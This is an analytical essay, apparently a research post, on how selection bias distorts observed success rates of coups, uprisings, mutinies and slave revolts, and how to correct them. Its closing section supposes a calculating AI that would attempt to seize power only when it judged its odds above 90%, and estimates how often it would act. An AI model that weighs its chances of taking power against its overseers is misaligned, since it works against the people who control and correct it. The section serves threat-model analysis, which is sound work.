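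To fit the game to data, Baker and colleagues assume that an attempt happens whenever b is above zero, and that b and θ each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The frequency of attempts then determines the average benefit, and their success rate determines the average strength. The dataset has 10,764 country-years, 839 of them with at least one coup, of which they count 376 as successful. The simplest version, which uses no other information about the countries, estimates the average of b at −1.42. This puts 7.8% of the bell curve above zero, matching the share of country-years with a coup. In those country-years, b averages about 0.45 and the critical strength averages about 0.27. For 45% of coups to succeed, average regime strength must be about 0.40.

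These figures depend on the assumed standard deviation of b, which is set to 1. Because the cost of failure is also set to 1, this is an assumption about how much the rewards of a coup vary relative to its risks, not just a choice of units as it would be in an ordinary probit. A standard deviation of 3 would fit the attempt and success rates equally well, so those rates alone cannot show which value is closer to the truth. With a standard deviation of 3, the average benefit among attempts would triple to about 1.4, and the threshold for somebody facing the average benefit would fall from 69% to 42%.

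When Baker and colleagues add economic and political variables, they have complete data for only 5,076 country-years, with 398 coups. Richer, faster-growing, longer-lasting and more democratic regimes have lower estimated benefits from a coup, and therefore fewer attempts. The estimates of regime strength are less precise because they rely only on country-years with a coup. Baker and colleagues then calculate how the record would change if one factor rose by one standard deviation in every country.

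| Factor that rises | Country-years with a coup | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | −7% | −8% | −6% |
| Coup-proofing | No change | −12% | +16% |
| Reliability of information | No change | −0.2% | +0.2% |

The second row is not evidence that coup-proofing fails to deter coups. Baker and colleagues allow coup-proofing to affect only regime strength, which can't deter anyone in their model, so the number of coups could not have changed, whatever the data.

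The 16% rise in successes does come from the data, but it probably doesn't mean that coup-proofing weakens regimes. Baker and colleagues suggest that rulers adopt it because they are already vulnerable. Powell instead found that attempts were less likely to succeed against divided armies. The studies differ in their coup data, measures of coup-proofing and statistical models, so it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results.

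The near-perfect information in the simple version also means that everybody joins a coup that succeeds and nobody joins one that fails. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and estimate a fuller version in which people make larger errors. They count coups with at least 90% participation as popular and those with at most 10% as conspiracies. The more often small coups succeed or large ones fail, the less accurate people's information must have been.

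But the Cline Center defines conspiracies as plots that never got past the planning stages, so they could hardly have succeeded. The estimate of how well participants judged the regime's strength therefore depends partly on that definition.

This model also leaves out the kind of selection that the earlier models were meant to measure. Baker and colleagues assume that the unmeasured influences on benefits and on regime strength are independent, because they doubt that data on attempts and outcomes could reveal a correlation between the two. Unlike the plotters in Capozza's model, theirs can't wait for a week when the regime is unusually weak.

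### What a year without an attempt can hide

None of these models uses data on plots that people considered and then dropped. They use country-years without a recorded attempt, which mix very different situations. There may have been nobody who wanted to overthrow the government, or plotters may have given up after months of meetings, or the police may have arrested them before they acted. Some of these years may also contain a failed attempt that no newspaper reported.

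After quarrelling with the army's commanders in 1966, Mobutu Sese Seko built up so many rival forces that by 1980 Zaire ranked in the top tenth of the world on two measures of divided armed forces. Powell argues that this deterred potential plotters. The analyst Steven Metz, whose 1996 report Powell quotes, thought the rival forces had kept coup attempts from succeeding but had not prevented them. Powell replies that Metz was counting plots that nobody put into operation. Powell is right by the data's definition, and those years count as having no attempt. But if Mobutu's security services stopped plots that were already under way, officers were less afraid to plot than the lack of recorded attempts suggests.

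The attempt equation can therefore show where attempts are common, but not whether poor odds, weak motives or good policing make them rare elsewhere. If plotters gave up because their prospects were hopeless, the missing attempts would mostly have failed, but if nobody had a motive, we learn nothing about the latent odds of success.

A larger sample of country-years would not solve this problem, because predictions about untried cases also depend on the assumed distributions. Suppose again that 4.3% of country-years have an attempt and half of the attempts succeed. Three sets of assumptions fit both rates exactly but give different average latent odds. The average is 50% if the unmeasured factors are uncorrelated and about 7% if their correlation is 0.709, Zhu's estimate. In the family of distributions used earlier, where plotters know their odds and share a threshold, the threshold is about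 41% and the average is about 15%.

Evidence about abandoned plots could help researchers choose between them. If researchers had many cases like that of Japan's Cherry Blossom Society, with some record of which regiments had promised to join, they could compare the abandoned plots with the ones carried out. They would still have to estimate how the abandoned plots would have ended, but they could base those estimates on evidence about actual plots instead of the shape of a curve.

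## How does selection work in mass uprisings?

A small group of coup plotters can call off its plan if a key regiment refuses to join. Nobody has that control over a mass uprising, because thousands of people decide separately whether to take part. An uprising also starts less visibly than a coup with tanks outside a palace, since a protest that may bring down a government can begin with one person holding a sign.

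The threshold rule for a single planner doesn't fit an uprising, because a protester has to consider how many others will join and may go ahead even if he sees no chance of changing the government.

### Hidden preferences

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, models how people choose between supporting the government and the opposition. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. In the model, each person ignores the benefits of a new government, because one more supporter barely affects the outcome, and considers only how others will treat them for their public position and how much they dislike pretending.

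Let x be a person's private support for the opposition, from 0 to 1, and let S be the share of people he expects to support it openly. In a simple version of the model, siding with the opposition is worth S + x to him, and siding with the government is worth (1 − S) + (1 − x). He prefers the opposition when

S + x > (1 − S) + (1 − x), or S > 1 − x.

Someone with x = 0.8 will therefore join once he expects just over 20% of people to do so. Granovetter (1978) had already used this kind of threshold to explain riots. "Crowd threshold" is a clearer name for it here, because it is a share of people, whereas a plotter's threshold is a chance of success.

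### One person's change of mind

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to the revolutions in Eastern Europe in 1989. He illustrates it with ten people, each of whom joins when the share already protesting reaches their threshold. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The first person protests whatever the others do, which brings the share to 10%. Everybody else needs at least 20%, so nobody joins.

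If a bad experience with an official lowers the second person's crowd threshold from 20% to 10%, she joins the first protester, which brings the share protesting to 20%. This is enough for the third person, whose arrival brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Only the last person, whose threshold is above 90%, stays at home.

The average crowd threshold has fallen only from 47% to 46%, a change that an opinion poll would easily miss even if people answered honestly. The result also depends on other people's thresholds. If the third person's threshold had been 30% instead of 20%, the second person's change of mind would have led to only two protesters and no revolution.

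Before the second person changed her mind, an observer would have seen a lone protester, just as he would have if the other nine had loved the government. A near-uprising can therefore leave no evidence that distinguishes it from ordinary discontent, or even from contentment. An abandoned coup plot at least involves meetings that somebody might later describe in a memoir.

Opposition leaders can't see these thresholds either. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him would not live to see Russia's revolution, and the monarchy fell within months. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would survive the protests in Iran, but the Shah fled the following January. Both men misjudged their prospects so badly that they could hardly have waited for good odds the way a well-informed general might.

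Kuran deliberately chose revolutions that took people by surprise, so these cases can't show how often revolutions are a surprise. They also leave out the occasions when a government looked secure and really was. Researchers need cases in which no uprising occurred to find out what makes one likely.

### A minimum size for campaigns

The best-known dataset on uprisings, Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO), leaves out movements that stay small. Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, compiles it with several co-authors. The latest version covers 627 mass mobilizations from 1900 to 2021, according to Harvard's Ash Center page *The Breakdown with Erica Chenoweth and Steve Levitsky (Ninth Session)*. An older version, the *NAVCO 2.0 Dataset*, has 250 campaigns from 1945 to 2006, all of them "maximalist", meaning they aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupying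 army or secede.

A nonviolent campaign needs at least 1,000 observed participants to be included in the data. If the police crush a movement when it has 200 members, it is left out, even if it had the same aims as one that grew large enough to count.

The next table uses invented figures to show how much such a rule can matter. In it, 1,000 movements each attract at least 100 people, and 30 eventually succeed, all of them after growing beyond 10,000 people.

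| Minimum size | Movements counted | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 1,000 people | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 10,000 people | 60 | 30 | 50% |

A movement that grows from 100 people to 1,000 has already partly succeeded, so counting only movements that reach 1,000 selects those that have done well so far. The resulting success rate can be accurate for movements that have reached that size but greatly overstate the chances of one that is about to start.

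The 1,000-participant rule may also distort comparisons between nonviolent and violent campaigns. In an early version of the data, covering 1900 to 2006, Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. The violent campaigns came mostly from lists of wars, which typically require 1,000 battle deaths instead.

Suppose that 20 of 100 nonviolent movements and 20 of 100 armed movements succeed. If 60 of the nonviolent movements collapse before they are large enough to be counted, the other 40 have a success rate of 50%. If only 20 of the armed movements collapse that early, the other 80 have a success rate of 25%. Nonviolence then looks twice as effective, although both methods worked equally often. The bias would favor armed movements if governments destroyed more of them early. This is quite possible, since a small armed cell gives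 the police an obvious reason to act.

Chenoweth and Stephan recognised this problem and asked specialists in nonviolent conflict to look for failed campaigns they had missed. They also pointed out that lists of armed conflicts, too, omit rebellions that governments crushed at the start. The specialists' check can add large failures that the compilers overlooked, but not movements that never reached the minimum size. The point about armed conflicts defends the comparison only if the data omit similar proportions of early failures for violent and nonviolent campaigns, and nobody knows whether they do.

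Chenoweth and Stephan also argue that nonviolent campaigns succeed largely because more people are willing to join them. If so, nonviolent movements may reach 1,000 participants more easily, and a list that excludes smaller campaigns would understate their advantage. The NAVCO team has since collected data on individual protests and attacks, partly because its lists of campaigns over-represent movements that had already matured. These data include smaller events, but only those that journalists reported.

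### Ships that did not mutiny

Navies kept records of ships whether or not their crews rebelled. Hechter, Pfaff and Underwood (2015), in *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion*, used such records to compare mutinous and peaceful ships in Britain's Royal Navy from 1740 to 1820. They counted a mutiny only if the crew seized the ship or stopped its normal operation, and found 62. They left out the fleet-wide mutinies of 1797 because those crews were influencing one another.

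For comparison, they picked 284 ship-years (one ship in one year) at random and found good enough records for 179. Their sample has about one mutiny for every three peaceful ship-years only because they chose to sample that way. Their list of the Navy's ships has about 4,400 names, so there was roughly one mutiny for every 70 ships over the whole period. Their later book used 64 mutinous ships, according to ASU News' *ASU professor receives book award for social science history* (2021).

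A sample like this can still show which conditions make mutiny more likely. Suppose there were 100 mutinies, half of them on ships with an outbreak of disease. Another 1,000 ship-years had an outbreak but no mutiny, and 10,000 had neither. The odds of mutiny were 50 to 1,000 with an outbreak and 50 to 10,000 without one, a tenfold difference. A researcher who keeps every mutiny but only 2% of the peaceful ship-years gets odds of 50 to 20 and 50 to 200, which is still a tenfold difference. But the share of ship-years with a mutiny rises from about 1% to 31% in the sample.

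The next table gives the estimated effects in one of Hechter and colleagues' regressions, converted into odds.

| Condition | Odds of mutiny multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Ten percentage points more of the crew sick | 8.1 |
| Reduced rations | 7.6 |
| Last year of a war | 6.8 |
| Serving in a fleet or squadron | 6.0 |
| An accident at sea | 5.2 |
| More marines on board | no clear effect |

These estimates are rough, and the usual margin of error for sickness runs from about 3 to 23. But the pattern fits the threshold rule. A sailor on a ship full of fever may die if he does nothing, so his value of waiting is negative and he should accept worse odds. Officers were no more likely to fall ill than their men, which makes it less plausible that sickness encouraged mutiny mainly by weakening command.

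Most mutineers wanted better treatment rather than escape, and they needed to be near somebody senior enough to grant it. This may explain the effect of serving in a fleet, even though other warships could help put down a mutiny. About 65% of the mutinies took place in harbours and anchorages, so mutineers may have been choosing places where they were more likely to get what they wanted. Marines, who were supposed to keep order on board, did not measurably deter mutiny.

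Crews could also get around the problem of hidden preferences. Before a mutiny, seamen often swore illegal oaths or signed a letter with their names arranged in a circle, so that nobody's name came first. Leaders learned from the signatures how many men would support them, and breaking an oath was risky because swearing it was already a hanging offence. Hechter and colleagues found oaths or protest letters in more than half of the mutinies. A crew of about 300 could thus organise much as coup plotters do, which would be far harder for the population of a city.

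Of the 62 mutinies, 45 resembled armed strikes and 17 were attempts to take the ship and escape the Navy. In about half, the mutineers achieved at least one of their stated goals. That figure is similar to the success rate of coups, but it measures something different, because some mutineers won concessions and were still hanged. In more than two thirds of cases, the authorities hanged convicted mutineers or punished them severely, usually with hundreds of lashes.

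Selection also affects the figure of one half. A mutiny counted only if the crew took over the ship or brought it to a halt, so the sample excludes plots that an informer betrayed and risings that officers stopped within minutes. Adding peaceful ships helps explain why mutinies happen, but it doesn't recover these early failures, and some of the "peaceful" ship-years may contain them.

### Revolts on slave ships

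Historians of the Atlantic slave trade can compare revolts with nearly all known voyages. The Wilson Quarterly's *Resisting Slavery* summarises work by the economic historian David Richardson, who used records of more than 27,000 voyages. He counted 392 revolts on board and 93 attacks from the shore by apparently free Africans between about 1650 and 1860. The shipboard revolts amount to about 1.5% of the voyages.

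Other estimates are higher. PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts* gives about 2% as the most reliable figure. Slavery and Remembrance, a guide to historical sites and museums, reports some form of African resistance on about one ship in ten, but that figure includes individual acts such as jumping overboard.

The list of voyages is more complete than the list of revolts. The SlaveVoyages database has some record of almost 80% of the vessels that landed captives, or about two thirds of all slaving voyages on a higher estimate of the slave trade's size. But a port record can show that a ship sailed without mentioning what happened on board. A voyage with no recorded revolt may have had one, so 1.5% is probably too low.

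Captives on slave ships sometimes revolted successfully. In 1729, those on the *Clare* drove off the crew and freed themselves near Cape Coast Castle, in what is now Ghana. But crews regained control far more often. Captives died in nearly every revolt, and crews tortured and killed people they suspected of planning one.

Under the threshold rule, it is surprising that the great majority of voyages have no recorded revolt. Suppose that freedom would be as good for a captive as a failed revolt would be bad, and that remaining enslaved would be 90% as bad as a failed revolt (B = C = 1 and W = −0.9). A single planner deciding for all the captives would then choose to revolt whenever the chance of success was above 5%.

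Part of the explanation is that captives were chained, unarmed and closely watched. Buckwalter notes that slavers knew about the danger and took considerable measures to prevent revolts, so on many voyages the odds may have been even lower than 5%. The other part is that no captive could decide for everyone. A successful revolt would free all of them, including those who hadn't fought, so each had a reason to let others take the risk. Data on voyages from 1750 to 1775 support this, since revolts were more frequent where there were fewer captives and where the captives had more in common.

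These voyages are strong evidence against treating the absence of revolt as consent. Almost everybody on board had a powerful motive to revolt, yet few revolts took place. Someone with only the list of revolts could not have known how much people on the other ships wanted freedom.

### The Vesey conspiracy

Counting revolts that never began is harder still, as historians' long dispute over Denmark Vesey's alleged plot shows. Vesey was a carpenter in Charleston, South Carolina, who had bought his freedom. In the summer of 1822 the city's authorities accused him of organising a huge slave uprising. Although no uprising had taken place, a special court had him and 34 other men hanged and more than 30 banished.

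For a long time most historians accepted that Denmark Vesey had planned an uprising. In 2001 the historian Michael Johnson argued that the court had largely created the conspiracy out of angry talk and rumours. Johnson compared the court's published report with the manuscript records of testimony and found important discrepancies. Witnesses had also testified under threat of death, and some saved their lives by accusing others.

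Other historians, including Douglas Egerton and Robert Paquette, defended the older account, citing evidence from outside the court and later memories among Black Charlestonians. In 2011 James Spady examined the earliest reports and found them credible, partly because informants had come forward before the mass arrests and the worst of the coercion.

The early reports make it more likely than not that some people were discussing an uprising. They are much weaker evidence for the thousands of recruits that witnesses described, because frightened witnesses had good reason to say what the court wanted to hear. In the disputed Syrian coup of 1968, fighting between army units gave evidence independent of the government's accusations. There was no such fighting in Charleston, and the people who knew most either testified under duress or died without confessing.

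Researchers compiling a dataset could give Vesey's plot a probability of being real, such as 70%, instead of counting it as a failed revolt or leaving it out. But they would also have to decide how far the planning had gone, because "plot" can mean a few men talking in a workshop or an organised force with a date for its attack, and the two would hardly have had the same chance of success.

Invented coup plots are also hard to tell from real ones, but the problem is worse for slave conspiracies because slaveholders controlled nearly all the written evidence. Deposed ministers and exiled officers often write memoirs, while most of the men the Charleston court condemned left no account of their own.

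### What carries over from coups

Data on uprisings also omit early failures, probably more often than data on coups do. A coup attempt by fifty soldiers counts even if it collapses in an hour, but a protest by fifty people with the same goal is too small for NAVCO, and newspapers may not mention it.

The odds of success that participants demanded are much harder to infer for mass uprisings than for coups, because the success rate of large campaigns depends heavily on the minimum size researchers chose for counting a campaign as large. Many participants also joined because others had, or because they could no longer bear to pretend they supported the government, rather than because they thought it would fall.

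Organisers of a campaign can wait for a rigged election or a rise in food prices before calling people into the streets, and this would select for better odds, as it does with coups. But they can't order a crowd to appear, and they learn how many people will come only after taking the risk.

Uprisings can also change the odds for coup plotters. In Romania in December 1989, according to *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania*, lower-ranking Communist officials, retired generals and officers of the Securitate, the secret police, had already been plotting against Nicolae Ceaușescu. They appear to have acted when a spontaneous uprising spread from Timișoara. The army at first helped to repress the uprising, then changed sides once soldiers saw that the regime was lost. An estimate of the plotters' chances based on the army's loyalty a month earlier would not have accounted for the effect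 of the uprising on that loyalty.

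## How can an observed rate be corrected?

Suppose a news agency reports that a group of colonels has surrounded the presidential palace. Anyone estimating their chance of taking power can use the observed success rate without correcting it for selection, because the colonels have already passed the same filters as the plotters in the record. They thought the attempt worth the risk, the police did not stop them, and a reporter heard about it.

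Matching the colonels more closely to past plotters would help more. In Albrecht and colleagues' data, combat officers succeeded in 29% of their attempts and elite officers in 76%, so it matters a great deal whether these colonels already belong to the political leadership.

Other questions do need a correction. The forecaster first decides which quantity the question asks for, then lists the filters between that quantity and the data. The forecaster then estimates how much each filter changes the rate and reports a range wide enough to cover the uncertainty in those estimates.

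| Question | Quantity wanted | Filters to correct for |
|---|---|---|
| Will the attempt now in the news succeed? | Success per recorded attempt | None |
| How often do attempts succeed, including unreported ones? | Success per attempt | News coverage |
| How often do people who plot a coup end up in power? | Success per plot | News coverage, early arrests, abandoned plots |
| What are the odds at a typical opportunity? | Mean latent odds | All of these, and the plotters' choice of when to plot or act |

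### One rate, many latent odds

The last question is the hardest because very different latent odds can produce the same observed rate. The table uses the family of distributions introduced earlier, in which a higher k means that more opportunities are nearly hopeless. In each row, half of all attempts succeed.

| k | Threshold | Mean latent odds | Share of opportunities taken | Opportunities needed for 491 attempts |
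|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 491 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 20% | 15% | about 3,200 |
| 9 | 44.4% | 10% | 0.5% | about 97,000 |

In the first row, plotters take every opportunity, so there is no selection. In the last row, they pass up about 199 in every 200. A count of opportunities would show which row is closest to the truth, but nobody has one.

Japan's Cherry Blossom Society abandoned two planned coups, so plotters don't take every opportunity. Common sense doesn't narrow the range much further. With about 12,000 country-years since 1950, the second row implies one opportunity per country every four years, and the third implies eight a year. Either could be right, depending on how promising an occasion must be to count as an opportunity.

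Even an exact count would be enough only if latent odds followed this family. Research on police searches shows why. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) model officers who search a stopped driver if the chance of finding drugs or weapons exceeds a threshold. The threshold model of coups works the same way, with opportunities in place of drivers, but police forces also record the drivers they stop and don't search.

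In one invented example, officers search 64% of a group of drivers and find something in 44% of the searches. These figures fit a rule of searching drivers whose chance of carrying something illegal is above 35%, but they also fit a threshold of 25% if that chance varies more among drivers. The unsearched drivers' average chance of carrying something illegal is about 30% under the first explanation and about 16% under the second. So even when the success rate and the number of opportunities are both known, the average chance of success in the untested cases can differ by nearly a factor of two.

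Simoiu and colleagues narrow the possibilities by comparing 4.5 million stops across 100 police departments in North Carolina. They assume that differences between racial groups follow a similar pattern in every department, so they have far fewer unknowns to estimate. Coup researchers could make a similar assumption about countries, but they have only a few hundred attempts and no equivalent of the stops.

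Economists who study police searches have also argued, as Capozza does, that the success rate equals the threshold. In a 2001 model by Knowles and colleagues, drivers carry contraband less often when they expect more searches, until the success rate of searches settles at the officers' threshold. Simoiu and colleagues cite the objection that this would require every driver to know exactly how likely he was to be searched. Capozza's argument similarly requires plotters to know their own prospects accurately.

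The same problem arises with lawsuits. Shavell showed that whatever share of trials plaintiffs win, they could have won any share of the settled cases had those gone to trial. Klerman and Lee add that researchers can seldom check what that share would have been, because no court rules on a settled case.

### Counting plots that the police stopped

Success per plot is easier to estimate than latent odds, because an arrest is at least an event that somebody may have reported. The Cline Center lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that the authorities broke up. If the true number of such conspiracies is m times 281, then

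success per plot = 472 / (880 + 281m).

This gives 41% for m = 1, 21% for m = 5 and 13% for m = 10.

The calculation assumes that no hidden plot succeeded. This is mostly safe, because a successful plot would normally have become a recorded coup, though a few may have ended in a ruler's quiet resignation. It also assumes that every recorded conspiracy was real. If governments had invented half of them and researchers had missed none, m would be 0.5 and the rate would be 46%. The formula leaves out plots that the plotters abandoned, and including them would lower the rate further.

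Other lists give some idea of m. Patrick McGowan's *African military coups d'état, 1956–2001* (2003) covers sub-Saharan Africa, and *Coups and Conflict in West Africa, 1955-2004* covers sixteen countries in that region. Both report more plots per attempt than the Cline Center does worldwide, and Ben Hammou and colleagues found an even higher ratio in Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The last two columns of the table show the results if the whole world had as many plots per attempt as each region.

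| Region | Successes | Failed attempts | Plots | Plots per attempt | Implied m | Success per plot worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1945–2026 | 472 | 408 | 281 | 0.32 | 1 | 41% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, 1956–2001 | 80 | 108 | 139 | 0.74 | 2.3 | 31% |
| West Africa, 1955–2004 | 44 | 43 | at least 82 | 0.94 | 3.0 | 28% |
| Three Middle Eastern countries, 1949–1968 | 13 | 9 | 40 | 1.82 | 5.7 | 19% |

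Some evidence therefore supports a range of about 19% to 41%, but m = 10 goes beyond anything in these lists. The evidence is thin because the African lists overlap, all three regional lists may include invented plots, and the Middle Eastern one also counts rumours. People may also plot more in these regions than elsewhere.

Data from the same three Middle Eastern countries can also be used to correct for unreported attempts. Scaling up the Cline Center's worldwide figures in proportion to the gaps that Ben Hammou and colleagues found in those countries gives about 558 successes, 612 failures and 1,873 plots. The success rate per attempt falls from 54% to 48%, and the rate per plot falls to 18%. The correction for plots is larger and rests on weaker evidence.

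Another weakness of scaling up is that it assumes the unobserved cases are, on average, like the observed ones. *The economic impact of cartels and anti-cartel enforcement* (Davies and Ormosi, 2014) describes this problem for cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices. A survey for the British competition authority suggested that the law deters five cartels for every one it catches. The deterred cartels would have done five times as much harm as those caught only if the two groups would have done the same harm on average, and the most damaging cartels may be unusually easy or hard to deter. The number five is also uncertain, since a later survey put it at 28.

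This objection has limited force for success per plot, because a plot that the police broke up failed, however promising it was. The objection matters much more for estimating how likely these plots would have been to succeed if the police had left them alone, because the plots in the record may have been unusually clumsy.

### Estimating unseen plots from overlapping lists

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals, can be used to estimate m instead of guessing it. Suppose one researcher searches newspapers and finds 60 plots in a region, while another searches memoirs and diplomatic archives and finds 40. Twenty plots are on both lists, so the newspapers covered half of the plots on the second list. If they also covered half of all plots, there were 120 plots. The two lists together contain 80, so 40 are missing from both.

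If two lists of plots have A and B entries and share C of them, the estimated total number of plots is A × B / C. *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling*, a text from the US National Academies, calls this the Petersen estimator. It works if the lists are independent, every plot is equally likely to be on a given list, and both lists cover the same set of plots.

*No News Is Good News* (Hendrix and Salehyan 2015) applied the method to reports of conflict in Africa by two news agencies, Associated Press and Agence France-Presse. It estimated that the agencies together covered about 76% of all events, and a much larger share of the more significant ones. Deadly events and events that the government repressed were more likely to appear in both agencies' reports. A plot that ends in a few quiet arrests is neither large nor deadly, so coverage of plots is probably well below 76%.

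The estimate is too low when both lists depend on the same sources. Suppose a government announces 100 of 200 plots and keeps the other 100 secret. Two researchers each find 80 of the announced plots and 10 of the secret ones. Even if they work separately, about 65 plots will appear on both of their 90-plot lists, and the formula will give a total of about 125. The lists together contain 115 plots, so the researchers would conclude that they had missed about ten, when they had missed 85.

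Published coup lists have this problem in a severe form, because their compilers borrow from one another:

- Powell and Thyne started from fourteen lists, including those of Luttwak, Marshall and Marshall, and the *World Handbook of Political and Social Indicators*.
- The Cline Center built its first version from five sources, including the same three, and later added Powell and Thyne's events.
- Marshall and Marshall checked their list against Powell and Thyne's in 2011 and added some cases as a result.

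If one compiler copied another's list completely, every entry would overlap and the formula would give an estimate of zero missing events. Checking the original sources would help only a little, since most are Western newspapers, which often rely on government announcements for news of plots.

Better models can allow for some dependence between sources. In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) studied 1,562 recorded incidents in which migrants died or went missing on the way to Europe. They grouped the sources for each incident into international organisations, governments, aid groups and the media. Because journalists may work from government press releases, their model allows reports from different groups to be correlated. They estimate that there were between 2,200 and 2,591 deadly incidents, so the record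 contains 60% to 71% of them. It contains a larger share of the deaths, 66% to 85%, because small incidents are the most likely to go unreported.

Researchers could try something similar with coups. The Cline Center publishes a document listing the sources for every event, and researchers could sort those sources into Western newspapers, regional newspapers, memoirs and so on. But capture-recapture depends on events with a single source, since a large number of them suggests that many other events have none. The Cline Center's two-source rule removes many of these single-source events.

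Zens and Sigman also had a problem that would affect estimates of the number of coups. One team had collected all the sources, and it may not have recorded a newspaper report of an incident it already knew about from the United Nations. Such omissions make the overlap between sources look too small and the estimated total too large. Powell and Thyne's preference for citing the New York Times likewise hides which other papers covered an event.

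Overlap between sources cannot reveal plots that left no trace in any of them. The economist Peter Ormosi met the same limit in *A tip of the iceberg?* (2011), which applied capture-recapture to cartels that the European Commission detected between 1985 and 2005. He used firms caught more than once to estimate how often the authorities catch a cartel, and concluded that they discover fewer than one in five. He treats this as an upper limit, because firms that are never caught are presumably better at hiding. His approach would not transfer easily to coups, since few officers who are caught plotting get the chance to plot again.

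### Worst-case bounds

When researchers can't estimate a filter's effect with any confidence, they can still calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates. They get the lowest by assuming that every unseen case would have failed, and the highest by assuming that every one would have succeeded.

With m = 5, the Cline Center's figures imply that the police stopped 1,405 plots. The average chance of success across attempts and stopped plots was 21% if all the stopped plots would have failed anyway, and 82% if they would all have succeeded. The true average lies between these figures, as long as m is right and luck did not greatly affect the recorded results. The range widens as more plots are hidden. It is 41% to 65% with m = 1, and 13% to 89% with m = 10.

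The same method works for latent odds. Let a be the share of opportunities that lead to an attempt, and s the success rate of attempts. Mean latent odds are at least a × s, if an attempt would have had no chance at any unused opportunity, and at most a × s + (1 − a), if an attempt would have been certain to succeed at every one. Suppose each country-year is one opportunity, 4.3% of them lead to an attempt, and half of the attempts succeed. Mean latent odds then lie between 2% and 98%.

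Assumptions about the unused opportunities can narrow this range.

| Assumption about unused opportunities | Mean latent odds |
|---|---|
| None | 2% to 98% |
| On average no better than the opportunities taken | 2% to 50% |
| All below a threshold of 40% | 2% to 40% |
| Part of the family of distributions used earlier | about 15% |

The assumption in the second row is reasonable for plotters who prefer better odds, even if they often misjudge them. It could fail in a mixed group, where a defence minister content with his position may pass up a 60% chance while a desperate captain accepts 20%. Applying the assumption to elite and combat officers separately is safer. The upper limits are then the two groups' success rates in Albrecht and colleagues' data, 76% for elite officers and 29% for combat officers.

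The 40% limit requires much stronger assumptions. All plotters would have to know their odds and share one threshold, which the record of combat officers makes hard to believe. The single figure of 15% requires both of these conditions and a particular shape for the distribution. Most of the extra information this figure seems to provide comes from those assumptions.

None of these assumptions raises the lower limit of 2%. To raise it, researchers would need evidence, perhaps from abandoned plots, that some unused opportunities were good ones.

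Evidence about the unseen cases can narrow these bounds. Davies and Ormosi ran simulations based on published estimates of how many cartels the law deters and how many it catches. On cautious assumptions, the harm that cartels would do without the law is at least six times the harm from detected cartels. On less cautious assumptions, it is 13.7 times as large.

Cartel researchers could do this partly because cartels have been legal in some times and places. Of the 1,504 price increases in their data, 359 come from legal cartels, which had no reason to hide and were not deterred by competition law. Coup researchers have no such comparison group, because coups are illegal everywhere.

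### A different kind of plotter

A forecaster may also need to apply the record to a plotter unlike those in it. The forecaster should then replace the recorded plotters' threshold with the new plotter's, and separately consider whether the new plotter's latent odds resemble theirs.

Two hypothetical officers face the same distribution of odds as past plotters. One is a comfortable general who acts only when the odds of success are above 80%, and the other is a major who expects a purge and acts at anything above 10%. The table shows how often each would succeed under the three explanations given earlier for the 50% success rate.

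| Explanation of the past 50% rate | General's success rate | Share of opportunities the general takes | Major's success rate | Share of opportunities the major takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, old threshold 0% | 90% | 20% | 55% | 90% |
| k = 4, old threshold 37.5% | 84% | 0.16% | 28% | 66% |
| k = 9, old threshold 44.4% | 82% | 0.00005% | 19% | 39% |

The three explanations imply nearly the same success rate for the general, because a threshold of 80% leaves only a narrow range of odds at which he would act. But depending on the explanation, he would act on anywhere from one opportunity in five to about one in two million. A forecaster could therefore be fairly sure that an attempt by the general would succeed and still have almost no idea whether to expect one.

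For the major, the success rate itself is uncertain. Under the second and third explanations, past plotters never acted at odds between 10% and their own threshold, so the record has no examples of many of the attempts he would make. Estimating the rate at a lower threshold therefore requires guessing about unobserved cases, while estimating it at a higher one requires discarding some observed cases.

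The new plotter's latent odds may also differ, in which case even the same threshold can produce a different success rate. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group 71% of borrowers repay, and in another 64% do, because the two groups have different distributions of risk.

The gap can be larger when the probabilities cluster around a few values. In an example by Simoiu and colleagues, officers search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. Drivers in one group have a 1% or 75% chance, and drivers in the other have a 1% or 50% chance. The officers apply the same threshold to both groups, but they find contraband in 75% of searches in the first group and 50% in the second.

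A retired general with the same threshold as a serving one might be in a similar position, because he no longer commands troops and his best opportunities may be much worse. To judge whether past odds apply to a new plotter, a forecaster would have to compare him with past plotters on the forces he controls, whom he can recruit without being reported, and how the government is likely to respond.

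The forecaster would also need to know how well the new plotter judges his own chances. The figures in the table are for a plotter who judges them perfectly. In the earlier example of plotters who made errors, a threshold of 50% led to a success rate of only 43%, and a general who insists on an 80% chance could likewise fall short of 80%.

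## What would the corrected rate say about an AI that weighs its odds?

A calculating AI would try to seize power only if it judged its chance of success to be above some threshold. A forecaster can therefore treat it like the comfortable general who insisted on an 80% chance. The table is for an AI that has a 90% threshold and is assumed to judge its odds correctly. Each row uses one of the three distributions of latent odds that fit the 50% success rate of human coups.

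| k | Success per attempt | Share of opportunities taken | Chance of any attempt in 1,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 4 | 92% | 0.01% | about 10% |
| 9 | 91% | one in a billion | one in a million |

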